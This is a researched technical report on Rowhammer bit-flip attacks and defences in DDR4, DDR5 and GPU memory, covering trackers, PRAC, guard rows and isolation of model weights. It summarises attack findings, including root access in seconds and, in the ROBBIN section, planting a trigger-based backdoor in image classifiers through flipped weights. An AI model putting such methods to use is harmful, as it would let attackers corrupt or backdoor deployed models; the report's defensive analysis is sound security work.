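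The first version of ZenHammer flipped bits on five of ten DDR4 modules with a Zen 2 processor and on none with a Zen 3. With better timing and speed, it succeeded on seven with Zen 2 and six with Zen 3, compared with eight on an Intel machine. These results contradicted the assumption that a different, poorly documented processor would keep such attacks out.

One module had flips only with the Zen 2 processor, and another had none on any of the three machines. The share of vulnerable modules therefore depends on the processor and the search as well as the memory. Blacksmith's result of 40 vulnerable modules out of 40 does not prove that every DDR4 module is easy to attack.

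ZenHammer flipped bits on only one of ten DDR5 modules, although that module had 41,995 flips in 256 megabytes. Jattke and colleagues suggested that better trackers, on-die ECC and a shorter refresh window protected the other nine.

Stronger memory cells could also explain DDR5's resistance to bit flips, but testing this required switching off refresh, and no general equipment could do that with desktop DDR5 modules. For *REFault*, Gloor, Jattke and Razavi built a device that sits between the module and the computer and changes the commands sent to the module. Jattke reports that the cells in the two DDR5 modules they measured were about as vulnerable as those in DDR4. The sample is small, but the result suggests that DDR5's resistance comes mostly from the defences around the cells.

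The Phoenix paper, by Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, describes DDR5 trackers whose blind spots are far fewer than in DDR4 and are spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit these blind spots, an attacker has to keep track of thousands of refresh commands. Earlier methods couldn't do this reliably because they occasionally missed a command and then hammered at the wrong times. Phoenix detects missed commands and corrects its timing.

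The attack flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules tested. On a desktop computer with default settings, it gave the attacker root access (full administrator rights) in as little as 109 seconds.

All 15 modules came from SK Hynix and dated from 2021 to 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the team tested them on only one AMD platform. The result is strong evidence about SK Hynix's trackers but little evidence of how many Samsung or Micron modules are vulnerable. Google, which took part in the work, says in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that it is still investigating how far the findings apply to other hardware.

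### The tracker in GDDR6

The graphics memory on an A6000 also has a tracker. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues inferred that it tracks 16 rows per bank. They evaded it much as TRRespass did, by hammering more rows than it could track and synchronizing the hammering with the refresh commands.

The card's figures suggest that 16 entries are too few. A bank has time for about 40 times the threshold of 12,300 row openings in one refresh window, so about 40 rows could reach the threshold.

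While developing GPUThor, Lin and colleagues found that the tracker refreshed victim rows only about once in 72 refresh intervals, or roughly every 100 microseconds. Earlier GPU attacks were built on the assumption that it could do so at every refresh command. GPUThor could open the aggressor row far more often by concentrating on it when the tracker was not sampling. This led to the double and triple flips that ECC on the A6000 could not repair.

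A low rate of protective refreshes is not enough for an attack to succeed. A bank can open rows only about 2,200 times in 72 intervals, less than a fifth of the threshold, so a single aggressor row could not do any damage if the tracker picked the right row each time.

But GPUThor opened an aggressor row up to 110,000 times in a refresh window, or about 480 times between two protective refreshes. At that rate, the tracker has to miss the row 25 consecutive times before the weakest cell flips. The large number of flips on these cards suggests that this happened regularly rather than by chance.

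The low rate would also make random selection much less effective than in the DDR4 example. With 2,200 openings between picks and a threshold of 12,300, the formula gives a chance of e^(−5.6), or about 1 in 270, that a row escapes selection. An attacker gets more than 40 refresh windows a second, so a row could escape within seconds. If the same chip picked a row at random at every refresh command, about every 30 openings, the chance would be smaller than 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. A designer would therefore have to improve both how the tracker chooses rows and how often it acts.

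These findings come from Ampere cards with GDDR6, and other cards may have different trackers.

### Does it help to keep the design secret?

Memory manufacturers don't publish how their trackers work. The security company Kaspersky writes that manufacturers withheld the details of DDR5's defences to make new attacks harder. Because the designs are secret, manufacturers are also free to change them between chip generations. Frigo and colleagues found that, in one pair of modules from the same manufacturer, the newer module could refresh several victim rows per command instead of one.

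A secret design can delay an attacker. Jattke and colleagues say that working out an unfamiliar tracker by hand takes weeks or months. When they ran Blacksmith on 19 low-power memory chips for phones, three recent ones showed no flips. The team then studied one of the three on a test board that let them control refresh. They found periods in which its tracker was inactive, and flipped bits on that chip too.

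For many chips, though, an attacker doesn't need to know the design. After the team disclosed Blacksmith, a fourth manufacturer asked them to test its memory, which they had never studied. The fuzzer produced its first bit flips on three devices after 13 minutes, 28 minutes and just under four hours.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for buyers. If a manufacturer published its tracker's design, anyone could calculate how many times a program can open a row before the chip refreshes the neighbours, and compare that number with the threshold. This would have revealed the four-row tracker's weakness before anyone bought the module. If the design is secret, a buyer can only test the tracker by attacking it, and a failed attack is weak evidence that the tracker works.

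Frigo and colleagues call the manufacturers' approach "security by obscurity" and point out that even large industrial customers have to rely on the manufacturers' claims. Those claims proved unreliable for the 11 modules marked "unlimited". Jattke and colleagues also call for defences with clear guarantees, and the Phoenix paper argues that future memory needs a counter for every row. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron confirmed receiving the Blacksmith team's findings, but none told the researchers what it planned to do.

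Publishing a weak tracker design would also help attackers, and a computer's owner can't replace the tracker in an installed chip. The critics' case for publishing designs is therefore strongest for new memory, where the manufacturer can still fix flaws that outsiders find. Google has supported open test platforms that let researchers examine DDR5 trackers without the manufacturer's help.

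## Can counting every row activation prevent flips?

The trackers built into DDR4 and GDDR6 chips failed because they followed too few rows or sampled them at predictable times. Other designs come with a calculation of the most times a program can open a row before the system refreshes its neighbours, or of the probability that a program exceeds a given number. These designs prevent flips only if the number of activations needed to flip a bit is no lower than the designer assumed.

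### Refreshing neighbours at random

The 2014 study of Rowhammer proposed a defence that needs no counters, called PARA. Each time the memory controller opens a row, it refreshes the neighbouring rows with a small probability *p*. The chance that a row reaches 10,000 activations without a protective refresh is

(1 − *p*)^10,000.

If *p* is 1 in 500, that is about 1 in 500 million. In the weakest DDR4 chips, a flip takes 10,000 activations of each of the two rows around the victim, so the controller has to miss 20,000 times in succession. The last column of the table shows how long this takes on average if an attacker hammers one bank continuously at 46 nanoseconds per activation.

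| Chance of a refresh per activation | Chance that one row reaches 10,000 | Average time until both rows do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 149 | 2 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 million | 180,000 years |

The last line follows Taneja and Qureshi (2026), who set *p* to 20 divided by the threshold in *From Fleet to Lab*. They aim for at most one failure per bank in 10,000 years. At that rate, a server processor with 768 banks would fail once in 13 years if an attacker hammered all of them continuously.

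PARA's weakness is that it refreshes rows even when nobody is attacking, and does so more often as the threshold falls. In Taneja and Qureshi's simulations, it slowed ordinary programs by 4.4% on average at a threshold of 3,000. At a threshold of 100, the same rule would require a refresh after every fifth activation.

The controller also doesn't know which rows are neighbours inside the chip. Earlier proposals assumed a command for refreshing the neighbours of a given row, but Taneja and Qureshi (2025) point out in *DREAM* that the standards never included it. DDR5 instead has Directed Refresh Management (DRFM), in which the controller names an aggressor row and the chip refreshes the rows around it. Each command occupies 8 or 32 banks, so the controller loses less bandwidth if it waits until several banks have a row to treat. Under continuous hammering, waiting cuts the loss from 27.8%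 to 3.5%.

### Counting in the memory controller

A controller that counts activations can save its refreshes for rows that need them. Graphene, a design from 2020, does this without a counter for every row. A DDR5 bank has time for about 620,000 activations in a refresh window, so at most 413 rows can reach 1,500 activations each. A table with slightly more than 413 entries can identify them all.

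When a program opens a row that is in the table, the controller adds one to that row's count. Otherwise it adds one to a shared spill counter. Once the spill counter exceeds the smallest count in the table, the new row takes over that entry and starts from the spill counter's value. A row's count can therefore be too high but never too low. The controller clears the table once per window, so an attacker could hammer a row just before and just after the reset. To allow for this, the controller refreshes the row's neighbours when its count reaches half the threshold.

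| Threshold | Entries per bank | Storage per bank |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 312 | 1,170 bytes |
| 3,000 | 416 | 1,560 bytes |
| 2,000 | 623 | 2,258 bytes |

At a threshold of 100, the table would need about 12,400 entries. The hardware has to compare every row it opens with all the entries at once, which takes a large circuit that uses a lot of power. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of bytes the table takes up, and Taneja and Qureshi give it as the main reason manufacturers haven't adopted the full design.

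The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a GPU. With about 500,000 activations per window and a threshold of 8,500 on each side of a victim row, an A6000 would need about 120 tracker entries per bank, compared with the 16 it has now. The larger tracker would take up about 170 kilobytes for the whole card.

Hydra (2022) reserves part of the DRAM to store a counter for every row. This saves space in the controller, but fetching a counter takes an extra memory access. According to *QPRAC* (2025), such designs have high worst-case slowdowns at thresholds below 100.

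BlockHammer (2021) delays accesses to rows that a program opens too often. At a threshold of 3,000, a row that opens at most once every 11 microseconds can't reach the threshold within a 32-millisecond window. BlockHammer works without information about which rows are neighbours, but it needs more counter space as the threshold falls, because more rows can reach the limit in one window. The delays would rarely affect ordinary programs at today's thresholds. The busiest row in Taneja and Qureshi's 22 test programs had 312 activations per window, so BlockHammer would start to slow such programs down at a threshold of a few hundred.

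### A defence in Microsoft's servers

Microsoft has built a defence called Sigries into its Cobalt 200 server processor. It divides each bank into sections and gives each section a small table like Graphene's. If a program opens too many different rows for the table to track, Sigries switches that section to random refreshes, as in PARA, and later switches back. Ordinary programs open few enough rows for the table to track, and they lose no speed.

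Taneja and Qureshi argue that switching back is unsafe. The table's guarantee depends on every row starting from zero, but a row could leave the random phase with 2,500 activations and no protective refresh. The table then allows another 1,500, for a total of 4,000, which exceeds the threshold of 3,000. They calculate that an attacker who moved from section to section could cause a failure in about one second. Microsoft hasn't published the settings, so this figure is based on estimates, and the researchers didn't try the attack on a real server. An attacker would also still have to get past the memory's own trackers.

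Their alternative, FiRM-D, avoids this by dividing a single budget of activations. One counter covers a group of 16 rows in each bank. The controller does nothing until the count reaches 1,250, then refreshes the neighbours of the next row in the group every 29 activations. An attacker can make 1,250 activations twice, before and after the counter is reset, and then at most 17 × 29 = 493 more before a refresh. The total is 2 × 1,250 + 493 = 2,993, just below 3,000.

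FiRM-D needs 544 bytes per bank and didn't slow ordinary programs in simulation. Those programs ran at about half speed during an attack that forced as many refreshes as possible.

### From refresh management to a counter in every row

Under Refresh Management (RFM), the memory controller counts activations for a whole bank and, after a set number, sends a command that gives the chip time for protective refreshes. The chip has to choose which rows to refresh, so RFM helps little if the chip has stopped tracking the aggressor row.

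Even perfect tracking leaves a problem of time. Suppose a chip knows every row's count but can treat only one aggressor row per four refresh intervals, during which a program can open rows 268 times. An attacker could start with 2,048 rows and spread the activations evenly over those the chip hasn't yet treated. The last row would receive

268 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,048) ≈ 2,200 activations.

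*MOAT* (Qureshi and Qazi, 2024) gives 2,195 as the lowest threshold such a chip can withstand. To withstand a lower one, the chip needs a way to stop the controller.

Per Row Activation Counting (PRAC), which the industry body JEDEC added to DDR5 in 2024, provides both the exact count and the stop signal. It works as follows:

1. Each row has extra cells that hold a counter. When the chip closes the row, it reads the counter, adds one and writes it back.
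2. If the count passes a level chosen by the manufacturer, the chip sends the controller an alert.
3. The controller may carry on for 180 nanoseconds and must then stop.
4. It sends one, two or four RFM commands. Each stalls the whole channel for 350 nanoseconds, according to *Loaded Dice* (2026).
5. The chip uses this time to refresh the victim rows, typically two on each side, and resets the aggressor row's counter.

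The counters take up little space. At one byte per row, a bank of 65,536 rows needs 64 kilobytes of counters, which *CnC-PRAC* (2025) equates to 64 rows, or 0.1% of the bank.

### Choosing a safe alert level

JEDEC let manufacturers choose the alert level and which rows to treat, and a poor choice can undo the protection. Panopticon, the Microsoft design that PRAC is based on, puts rows that reach a set count into a queue and treats them in order of arrival. Qureshi and Qazi showed that a row could still be activated while it waited in the queue, and could reach 1,152 activations in a design meant for a threshold of 128.

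Their own design, MOAT, always treats the row with the highest count. With an alert level of 64, it would protect chips with a threshold of 66 if the memory stopped immediately. But three activations fit into the 180 nanoseconds after an alert, and the standard requires at least one more before the next. In the worst case, an attacker has brought thousands of rows to the alert level in advance. Each alert then removes one row and allows four more activations, which the attacker spreads over the rest. With *n* rows, the last one gains about

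4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

For 3,000 rows, that is 34. Qureshi and Qazi's fuller model gives 35, so an alert level of 64 is safe for a threshold of 99. An alert level of 128 is safe for a threshold of 161. The margin is slightly smaller, at 33, because the attacker has time to prepare fewer rows.

These levels are far below what current memory needs. The lowest threshold that Kim and colleagues found in 2020 was 4,800, so a manufacturer could set a much higher alert level and still keep a wide margin. The margin matters because the lowest threshold in a chip varies between measurements, by at least 21% according to *DiscoRD* (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026).

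### What PRAC costs

MOAT slowed simulated programs by 0.28% on average with an alert level of 64, and by almost nothing with 128. *QPRAC*, which describes a later design with a queue ordered by count, reports that MOAT slows programs by 3.6% at a level of 16, or by 0.7% if the chip also treats a row during every refresh interval.

But these figures cover only the alerts. The chip also takes time to update a counter whenever it closes a row, even when there is no attack. The standard raises the closing time from 16 to 36 nanoseconds but shortens another step, so the minimum time between two activations rises only from 48 to 52 nanoseconds. A program that needs a different row still has to wait for the old one to close. With the longer timings included, Taneja and Qureshi put the average slowdown at 8.4%.

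That estimate comes from a simulator. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware*, tested the timings on real machines and found much smaller losses than in simulations. Designers are also trying to shorten the update. *CnC-PRAC* keeps the counters in a separate part of the chip and updates several at once. Nazaraliyev, Ganjisaffar and colleagues (2025), in *PRACtical*, also propose pausing only the affected bank during an alert.

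The alerts give an attacker a new way to slow other users down. Qureshi and Qazi calculate that hammering one row reduces the memory's throughput by about 10%, and that spacing out alerts across 17 banks reduces it by 52%. They don't regard this as a serious new threat, because a program can already cause similar delays by competing for the same banks. But *JENGA* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly measured average slowdowns on general-purpose computers, whereas a real-time system can fail if a single long delay makes it miss a deadline.

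Alerts can also leak information, because they depend on how often programs open particular rows, and anyone sharing the channel can detect the resulting pause by timing their own reads. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) proposes sending RFM commands on a fixed schedule, regardless of program activity, so that the pauses leak nothing. This slows programs by 3.4% at a threshold of 1,024. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) finds timing leaks in RFM-based defences too.

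### Damage that a count misses

A counter adds one whether a row stays open for 30 nanoseconds or 30 microseconds, so it doesn't measure the extra disturbance from RowPress. Researchers described this effect in 2023: holding a row open longer reduces the number of activations needed to flip bits in nearby rows. If RowPress lowered a threshold of 20,000 activations about a thousandfold, as in the HBM2 tests, about 20 activations would be enough to flip a bit, and an alert at 64 would come too late.

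Qureshi and Qazi leave RowPress out of their proof and suggest addressing it with changes to the chip's circuits. Taneja and Qureshi rely on the controller to close rows promptly. Doing so slows a program that soon returns to the same row, but it may slow a GPU only slightly when it reads weights in order. An A6000 channel can deliver a full 2-kilobyte row in about 64 nanoseconds, after which the row is no longer needed. A designer still has to know how long a row can safely stay open, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *ScaleDisturb* that the damage depends strongly on the timing of accesses.

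Qureshi (2026) notes in *SALT* that PRAC also assumes the damage stays within two rows on either side of the activated row. If the damage reaches further, as the column effect suggests it can, the chip may count activations correctly but still refresh too few rows.

Flips are harder to prevent in memory that does calculations itself by opening several rows at once, which some researchers propose for AI. Yüksel, Sood and colleagues (2025) found in *PuDHammer* that opening rows this way can lower the threshold for flips by a factor of up to 159. A version of PRAC adapted to such memory slowed programs by 48% on average.

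### Which products use these defences?

In 2025, Lin and colleagues wrote in GPUHammer that they knew of no commercial system with RFM or PRAC. The Cobalt 200 processor now counts activations, but in its controller and without PRAC. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| Memory | Standard | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | RFM and DRFM; PRAC optional | No processor publicly known to use PRAC |
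| LPDDR6 | PRAC | No product publicly known to use it |
| HBM3 | RFM | None known to Lin and colleagues in 2025 |
| HBM4 | PRAC unconfirmed | Unknown |
| GDDR7 | PRAC unconfirmed | Unknown |

Google, which helped develop PRAC, says current DDR5 systems don't support it and that it will arrive with later versions of DDR5 and with LPDDR6. In July 2026, Cojocar and Leong wrote in Intel's *RowHammer* post that the controller has to support PRAC and use different timings, and that DDR5 doesn't allow PRAC and DRFM to run together. They name no processor that uses PRAC. A server owner therefore can't get PRAC just by buying new memory modules. Old modules will also stay in use for a long time, because large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers. Taneja and Qureshi expect today's DDR5 to stay in service for more than a decade.

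There is even less evidence for GPUs. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues suggest that RFM in some GDDR6X chips may be one reason their attack found no flips there. They recommend RFM, PRAC or counters in the controller for future cards, but say nobody has yet explored their overhead on GPUs. The owner of an A6000 can't add any of them, since they require changes to the memory chips, the GPU's controller or both.

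## Can weights be kept physically apart from an attacker's memory?

Hammering a row can't flip bits in another bank, and it rarely flips bits more than a few rows away in the same bank. *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) cites tests in which flips appeared up to six rows from the hammered row. Keeping the weights more than six rows from an attacker's data protects them however few activations it takes to flip a bit, and it doesn't rely on trackers or ECC. But the system may have to leave some memory empty.

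### What guard rows cost

A guard row is a row the system leaves empty so that flips in it do no harm. The diagram shows eight rows of a bank that tenants A and B share, assuming flips reach only the next row.

| Row | Guard row beside every data row | Guard row only between tenants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | empty | A |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | empty | A |
| 5 | B | empty |
| 6 | empty | B |
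| 7 | B | B |
| 8 | empty | B |
| Rows in use | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

ZebRAM, a system from 2018, uses the striped pattern. It protects every data row from every other, so it works without tracking who owns which row. If flips reach *g* rows, each data row needs *g* guard rows, and the share of memory lost is *g*/(*g* + 1). That is 50% for one guard row, 67% for two and 80% for four. Guarding only the border wastes far less memory for large tenants. With four guard rows for every 1,000 rows of data, the loss is 0.4%.

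In *ZebRAM* (2018), Konoth, Oliverio and colleagues say their system uses all available memory by treating the guard rows as swap space, a slower store for data that programs don't currently need. The system checks this data for damage before use. In *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024), Saxena, Wang and Daglis say this design makes programs three times slower once they use 70% of the memory. They also consider the swap space unsafe today, because a few thousand activations can now flip a bit and an attacker can cause that many by repeatedly fetching swapped data. A language model would gain little from the swap space because it reads nearly all its weights for every token, so in effect ZebRAM halves the size of the model that fits.

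### Systems for ordinary processors

CATT, a well-known defence from *CAn't Touch This* by Brasser, Davi and colleagues, protects only the kernel, the core of the operating system. It divides each memory bank into one part for the kernel and one for ordinary programs, with at least one empty row between them. Model weights belong to an ordinary program, so they lie in the same part as the attacker's data. CATT doesn't fully protect even the kernel. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that hammered video buffers, which belong to the kernel but which programs may use. Another attack made the processor hammer page tables in the kernel's part, which it reads whenever it looks up an address for a program.

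SoftTRR protects page tables by interrupting programs that access nearby rows. It counts these accesses and refreshes the page tables before the count gets too high. Page tables take up very little memory, so the interruptions are manageable. But weights fill gigabytes, and the rows near them mostly hold other weights, so the same method would keep interrupting the model as it read its own weights.

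RIP-RH could be used to protect weights. It gives selected programs their own areas of DRAM and prevents them from sharing memory with other programs, because an attacker could otherwise hammer the shared part. Two services that use the same public model would therefore each need their own copy of it.

*Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) separates the memory of virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud providers rent out, with hardly any guard rows. Each memory bank consists of blocks called subarrays, typically with 512 to 2,048 rows each, and the method depends on the assumption that hammering in one subarray can't flip bits in another. A server spreads each page of memory over many banks so that it can read them in parallel, so Siloz reserves the subarray with the same number in every bank. On the test server, the smallest amount of memory a virtual machine can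 receive is therefore 192 banks × 1,024 rows × 8 kibibytes, or 1.5 gibibytes. Average speed stayed within 0.5% of normal.

That unit is too large for most individual programs. When Saxena and colleagues imitated Siloz on a 128-gigabyte server running many programs, an average of 33% of the memory was reserved for programs that didn't use it. Their own system, Citadel, reserves 16 rows at a time across all banks (16 megabytes), and two of those rows are guard rows. A program that grows into the next 16 rows needs no new guard rows there, because it could only hammer its own memory. Programs smaller than 12 megabytes go into a small striped area like ZebRAM's.

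Citadel lost 1.6% of memory to guard rows and stranded another 5.8%, a total of 7.4%, without slowing programs. (A summary of the 2025 conference version on S3 Wiki gives 7.2%.)

| System | What it protects | Covers weights in main memory? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATT | Kernel | No | At least one empty row per bank |
| SoftTRR | Page tables | No | Interruptions near page tables |
| RIP-RH | Selected programs | Yes, if the operator selects the model's program | Separate areas, no shared memory |
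| ZebRAM | Every data row | Yes | 50% of memory, or 67% with two guard rows; less with slow swap space |
| Siloz | Virtual machines from one another | Yes, against other virtual machines | Speed within 0.5%; 33% of memory stranded with many small programs |
| Citadel | Programs from one another | Yes, against other programs | 7.4% of memory, no slowdown |

Weights are easy to isolate because they form a large block that rarely changes size. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, or about 13,400 rows on Citadel's test server, counting each row across all banks. If those rows are contiguous, two guard rows add 0.015% to the memory used. In Siloz, the same model takes up nine units and leaves 3.4% of their space free for the program's other data.

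### When neighbours aren't where software expects them

Half-Double flipped bits two rows from the aggressor, which showed that the single guard row in the older designs was not enough. Citadel uses two guard rows, while Loughlin and colleagues recommend four for current server modules. With four, the memory Citadel loses in the worst case would double from 12.5% to 25%.

Guard rows don't help if they are in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly all the isolation systems they surveyed treat rows with consecutive numbers as physical neighbours. But DDR4 modules renumber some rows to simplify their wiring. A module's chips work together in groups called ranks, and in every second rank the module swaps several pairs of bits in the row number, including the fourth and fifth from the right. Rows 8 (01000) and 16 (10000) therefore swap positions in those ranks.

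Suppose the software gives rows 0 to 15 to an attacker, leaves row 16 empty and puts weights in rows 17 to 31. With only this renumbering, the physical order is:

| Position on the chip | Row number in software | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0–7 | attacker's data |
| 8 | 16 | empty |
| 9–15 | 17–23 | weights |
| 16–23 | 8–15 | attacker's data |
| 24–31 | 24–31 | weights |

The attacker's data now border the weights in three places, and the guard row protects only one of them. Software that knows the rule for swapping rows can correct for it, and Citadel keeps a table to do so. Siloz needs no correction if the number of rows in a subarray is a power of two, as on its test server, because the swaps then keep each row within its own subarray.

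Repairs are harder to account for because manufacturers replace defective rows with spares elsewhere on the chip and don't tell the memory controller where the spares are. Loughlin and colleagues cite a repair rate of 0.15% of rows in server modules. They saw no sign of repairs that crossed a subarray border in their own modules. If there were such repairs, they would take the affected pages out of use, but the operator would have to find those pages first.

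The column effect is a more basic problem for Siloz, because those experiments found that hammering can disturb cells in as many as three subarrays. If the three are the aggressor's own subarray and one on each side, Siloz would need an empty subarray between virtual machines. A virtual machine with 32 gibibytes takes 22 units, so one more would add about 4.5% to its memory use. Citadel's two or four guard rows don't stop an effect that reaches across hundreds of rows.

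Kawasaki and Akiyama (2025), in *A Simulation-based Evaluation Framework for Inter-VM RowHammer Mitigation Techniques*, tested Siloz and Citadel in a simulator with three ways of assigning addresses to rows. Without a defence, flips reached the other virtual machine in all three. With Siloz they stayed in the attacker's own subarrays, and with Citadel they landed in guard rows. But the simulator allows no disturbance between subarrays, and the software is given the order of the rows. The test supports the logic of the two designs but does not cover hidden remapping or the column effect.

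### Dividing a GPU between customers

These systems manage main memory. On an NVIDIA graphics card, the driver controls where data are stored, and Lin and colleagues suggest in GPUHammer that similar isolation could work there if the driver supported it.

Separation would probably take up little memory. On an A6000, the rows with the same number in all 384 banks together hold 768 kibibytes. Rows that disturb each other can appear up to 15 apart on this card, so a driver might leave 15 empty rows at each border to be safe. Each border would then take up about 11 mebibytes, or 0.02% of the card's memory. This estimate assumes that the GPU spreads its pages over the banks much as a server does.

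The risk currently depends on how customers share the card. With time-slicing, they take turns using the processor, but their data can stay in memory together and end up in the same bank. Lin and colleagues name NVIDIA's GPU Operator and Google Kubernetes Engine as tools that allow such sharing.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature gives each customer separate memory channels with their own banks, so two customers' data never share a bank. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. Lin and colleagues conclude that both would stop their attack between customers, but they left testing this to future work. Their later study, GPUBreach, also excluded MIG because it is mainly a feature of server GPUs with HBM, on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer. MIG is therefore mostly missing from GDDR6 cards, where it is needed. A provider can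 get the same separation on an A6000 by renting the whole card to one customer at a time.

Partitioning can slow programs down. A customer with half the channels gets half the memory bandwidth, even when the other half of the GPU is idle. Under time-slicing, that customer could use the full bandwidth whenever nobody else was running a program. The difference matters most when generating text.

### What a partition leaves exposed

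A partition doesn't protect a customer from code in their own job. If a company loads its model onto a rented GPU and also runs an untrusted library or a program uploaded by a user, that code can share banks with the weights. Siloz has the same limit inside a virtual machine. Citadel can separate programs from each other, but it can't separate a malicious library from the program that loads it. Saxena and colleagues propose letting programmers put sensitive data in a separate area, but their prototype doesn't support this yet.

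Page tables need separate protection because a virtual machine that corrupts the tables governing its own memory might escape the partition. Siloz stores the host's copies of these tables between guard rows, which takes 32 rows per bank, or 0.024% of the memory. Newer Intel and AMD processors can instead check the tables for damage, although a failed check may still stop the machine.

Lin and colleagues found for GPUBreach that the GPU driver places page tables in regions of 2 megabytes. The first region is far from programs' data, but when it fills up, the driver takes the next one from memory that programs also use. The attackers could force this with only 1 GB of their own data. Reserving a separate area for page tables would block that step. With the smallest page size, 4 kibibytes, each page-table entry takes 8 bytes, so mapping all of an A6000's memory once takes 96 mebibytes, or 0.2%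 of that memory.

The reserved area may be too small for all the page tables, since every program has its own and can map more memory than the card contains. If the area filled up, the driver would have to refuse new mappings or set up another guarded area. Tables inside the area could also disturb one another if an attacker made the GPU read them often enough, as happened on ordinary processors. Citadel's design therefore isolates each page of page tables separately.

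CTA, another system in Zhang and colleagues' survey, relies on the direction of flips instead of distance. It puts the page tables at the top of memory, in rows whose cells fail only from 1 to 0. A flip can then only lower the address in an entry, so the entry never points to another page table. An A6000 would need the reverse arrangement, because most of its flips go from 0 to 1. The driver would also have to avoid rows with cells that fail the other way.

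### Choosing where the weights land

An attacker who shares a bank with a model still has to get the right weights onto weak cells. GPUHammer relied on a memory manager that immediately reused any memory the attacker released. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) used precise control over placement to plant a backdoor, a change that leaves a model working almost normally until its input contains a trigger. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of an image, and it made the model give an answer the attacker had chosen.

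Earlier backdoor attacks picked the best bits to flip and then looked for memory cells in the right positions. But hammering usually flips other weak cells in the same page too, which can ruin the model or the backdoor. Roy and colleagues instead started from the memory, recording every flip that each page of DRAM produced and then estimating how those flips would affect each page of weights. For every page of weights, they ran the model with all the flips from each of the 20 most promising DRAM pages. They kept the DRAM page that strengthened the backdoor most without reducing ordinary accuracy too much.

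The attack worked on three DDR4 modules, one each from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Two small image classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer for about 90% of images with the trigger. Their accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack. Attacking the 8-bit models required flipping bits in only 13 to 48 memory pages.

The 90% figure overstates the effect of the flips, because the trigger also worked on undamaged models. On undamaged ResNet-20, one of the classifiers, it succeeded 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. In the tests on the Micron module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

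Roy and colleagues propose keeping weights off pages with known weak cells. This restored ResNet-20's accuracy to 91% on the Micron module and left the trigger no more effective than on an undamaged model. It also makes 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of the pages they tested on the three modules unavailable for weights, though the system could still use those pages for less sensitive data.

A list of weak cells protects only against flips that the defender has managed to produce. GPUThor found thousands of times as many weak cells on an A6000 as GPUHammer had, so a list from 2025 would have missed almost all of them. Even a complete list would be of little use on that card, because NVIDIA's driver normally allocates memory in 2-mebibyte pages, and at GPUThor's density each page would contain about 220 weak cells.

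### Random placement and delayed reuse

Lin and colleagues suggest making memory placement unpredictable. On NVIDIA GPUs, a program that allocates nearly all the memory gets the same physical locations on every run, so an attacker can reuse one map of the card. If the driver randomised the locations, the attacker would have to map the card again for each run. This might slow programs, because the GPU looks up addresses fastest when memory is in large continuous pieces. The memory manager could also wait before reusing released memory or choose free pages at random, though this would use more memory.

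Randomising only the addresses that a program sees doesn't stop an attacker from influencing where weights land in physical memory. Linux already does this, yet Abumandour and colleagues steered a model's most sensitive numbers onto weak pages of ordinary main memory. The loading program requests memory in an order that depends only on the shapes and types of the model's data. The attackers learned that order by loading a dummy model with the same architecture. They then released weak pages at the right moments, because Linux gives out the most recently released pages first. With 16 weak pages, at least half of the attacks on each of four language models reduced it to guessing on a multiple-choice test.

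A fixed delay wouldn't solve this, because the attacker could release other memory until the weak page's turn came. Random selection is stronger, because with 1,000 free pages the chance of placing 13 pages of weights exactly as ROBBIN requires is about 1 in 10³⁹. But an attacker can reduce the number of free pages by filling the memory. In GPUBreach, the attacker kept the card almost full and then released the region where they wanted the driver to put a page table. A driver that chose at random would therefore also need a reserve of free pages that programs couldn't claim.

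Random placement does much less against an attacker who only wants to ruin a model. At the density of weak cells GPUThor reached on an A6000 with ECC off, a gigabyte of 16-bit weights would have about 7,000 top exponent bits on weak cells wherever the driver put it, though the attacker would still need access to rows near some of them. GPUHammer found only a few weak cells, and random placement would have made those much harder to use.

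## Does moving or locking the rows that hold important weights protect a network?

Guard rows keep an attacker's data away from the weights, but they leave memory unused. A system can instead move rows while programs run, so that no row stays beside the same neighbours long enough to flip their bits. Researchers first proposed this for memory in general, and later designs focus on the rows that hold a neural network's most sensitive weights.

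### Moving the row that does the damage

Saileshwar, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Row-Swap*, proposed moving any row that a program opens too often. The memory controller counts activations with a table like Graphene's. Each time a row accumulates another 800 activations within a refresh window, the controller swaps its contents with those of a random row in the same bank. It records the new locations in a second table, which it checks on every access. The controller doesn't need a map of which rows are neighbours inside the chip. It also sends no protective refreshes, which the Half-Double attack relied on.

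The figure of 800 is one-sixth of 4,800, the lowest threshold known at the time. An attacker can therefore succeed only by luck, if six batches of 800 activations happen to fall on the same place. A DDR4 bank has 131,072 rows in this design and time for about 1,700 batches in a 64-millisecond window. By the birthday estimate, the expected number of places that receive six batches is

131,072 × (1,700 / 131,072)⁶ / 720 ≈ 1 in 1.2 billion

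per window, or one success in 2.3 years of continuous hammering. Saileshwar and colleagues also put the protection at several years. But if five batches were enough, the same estimate would fall to less than two days, so the scheme has little room for activations that nobody counts.
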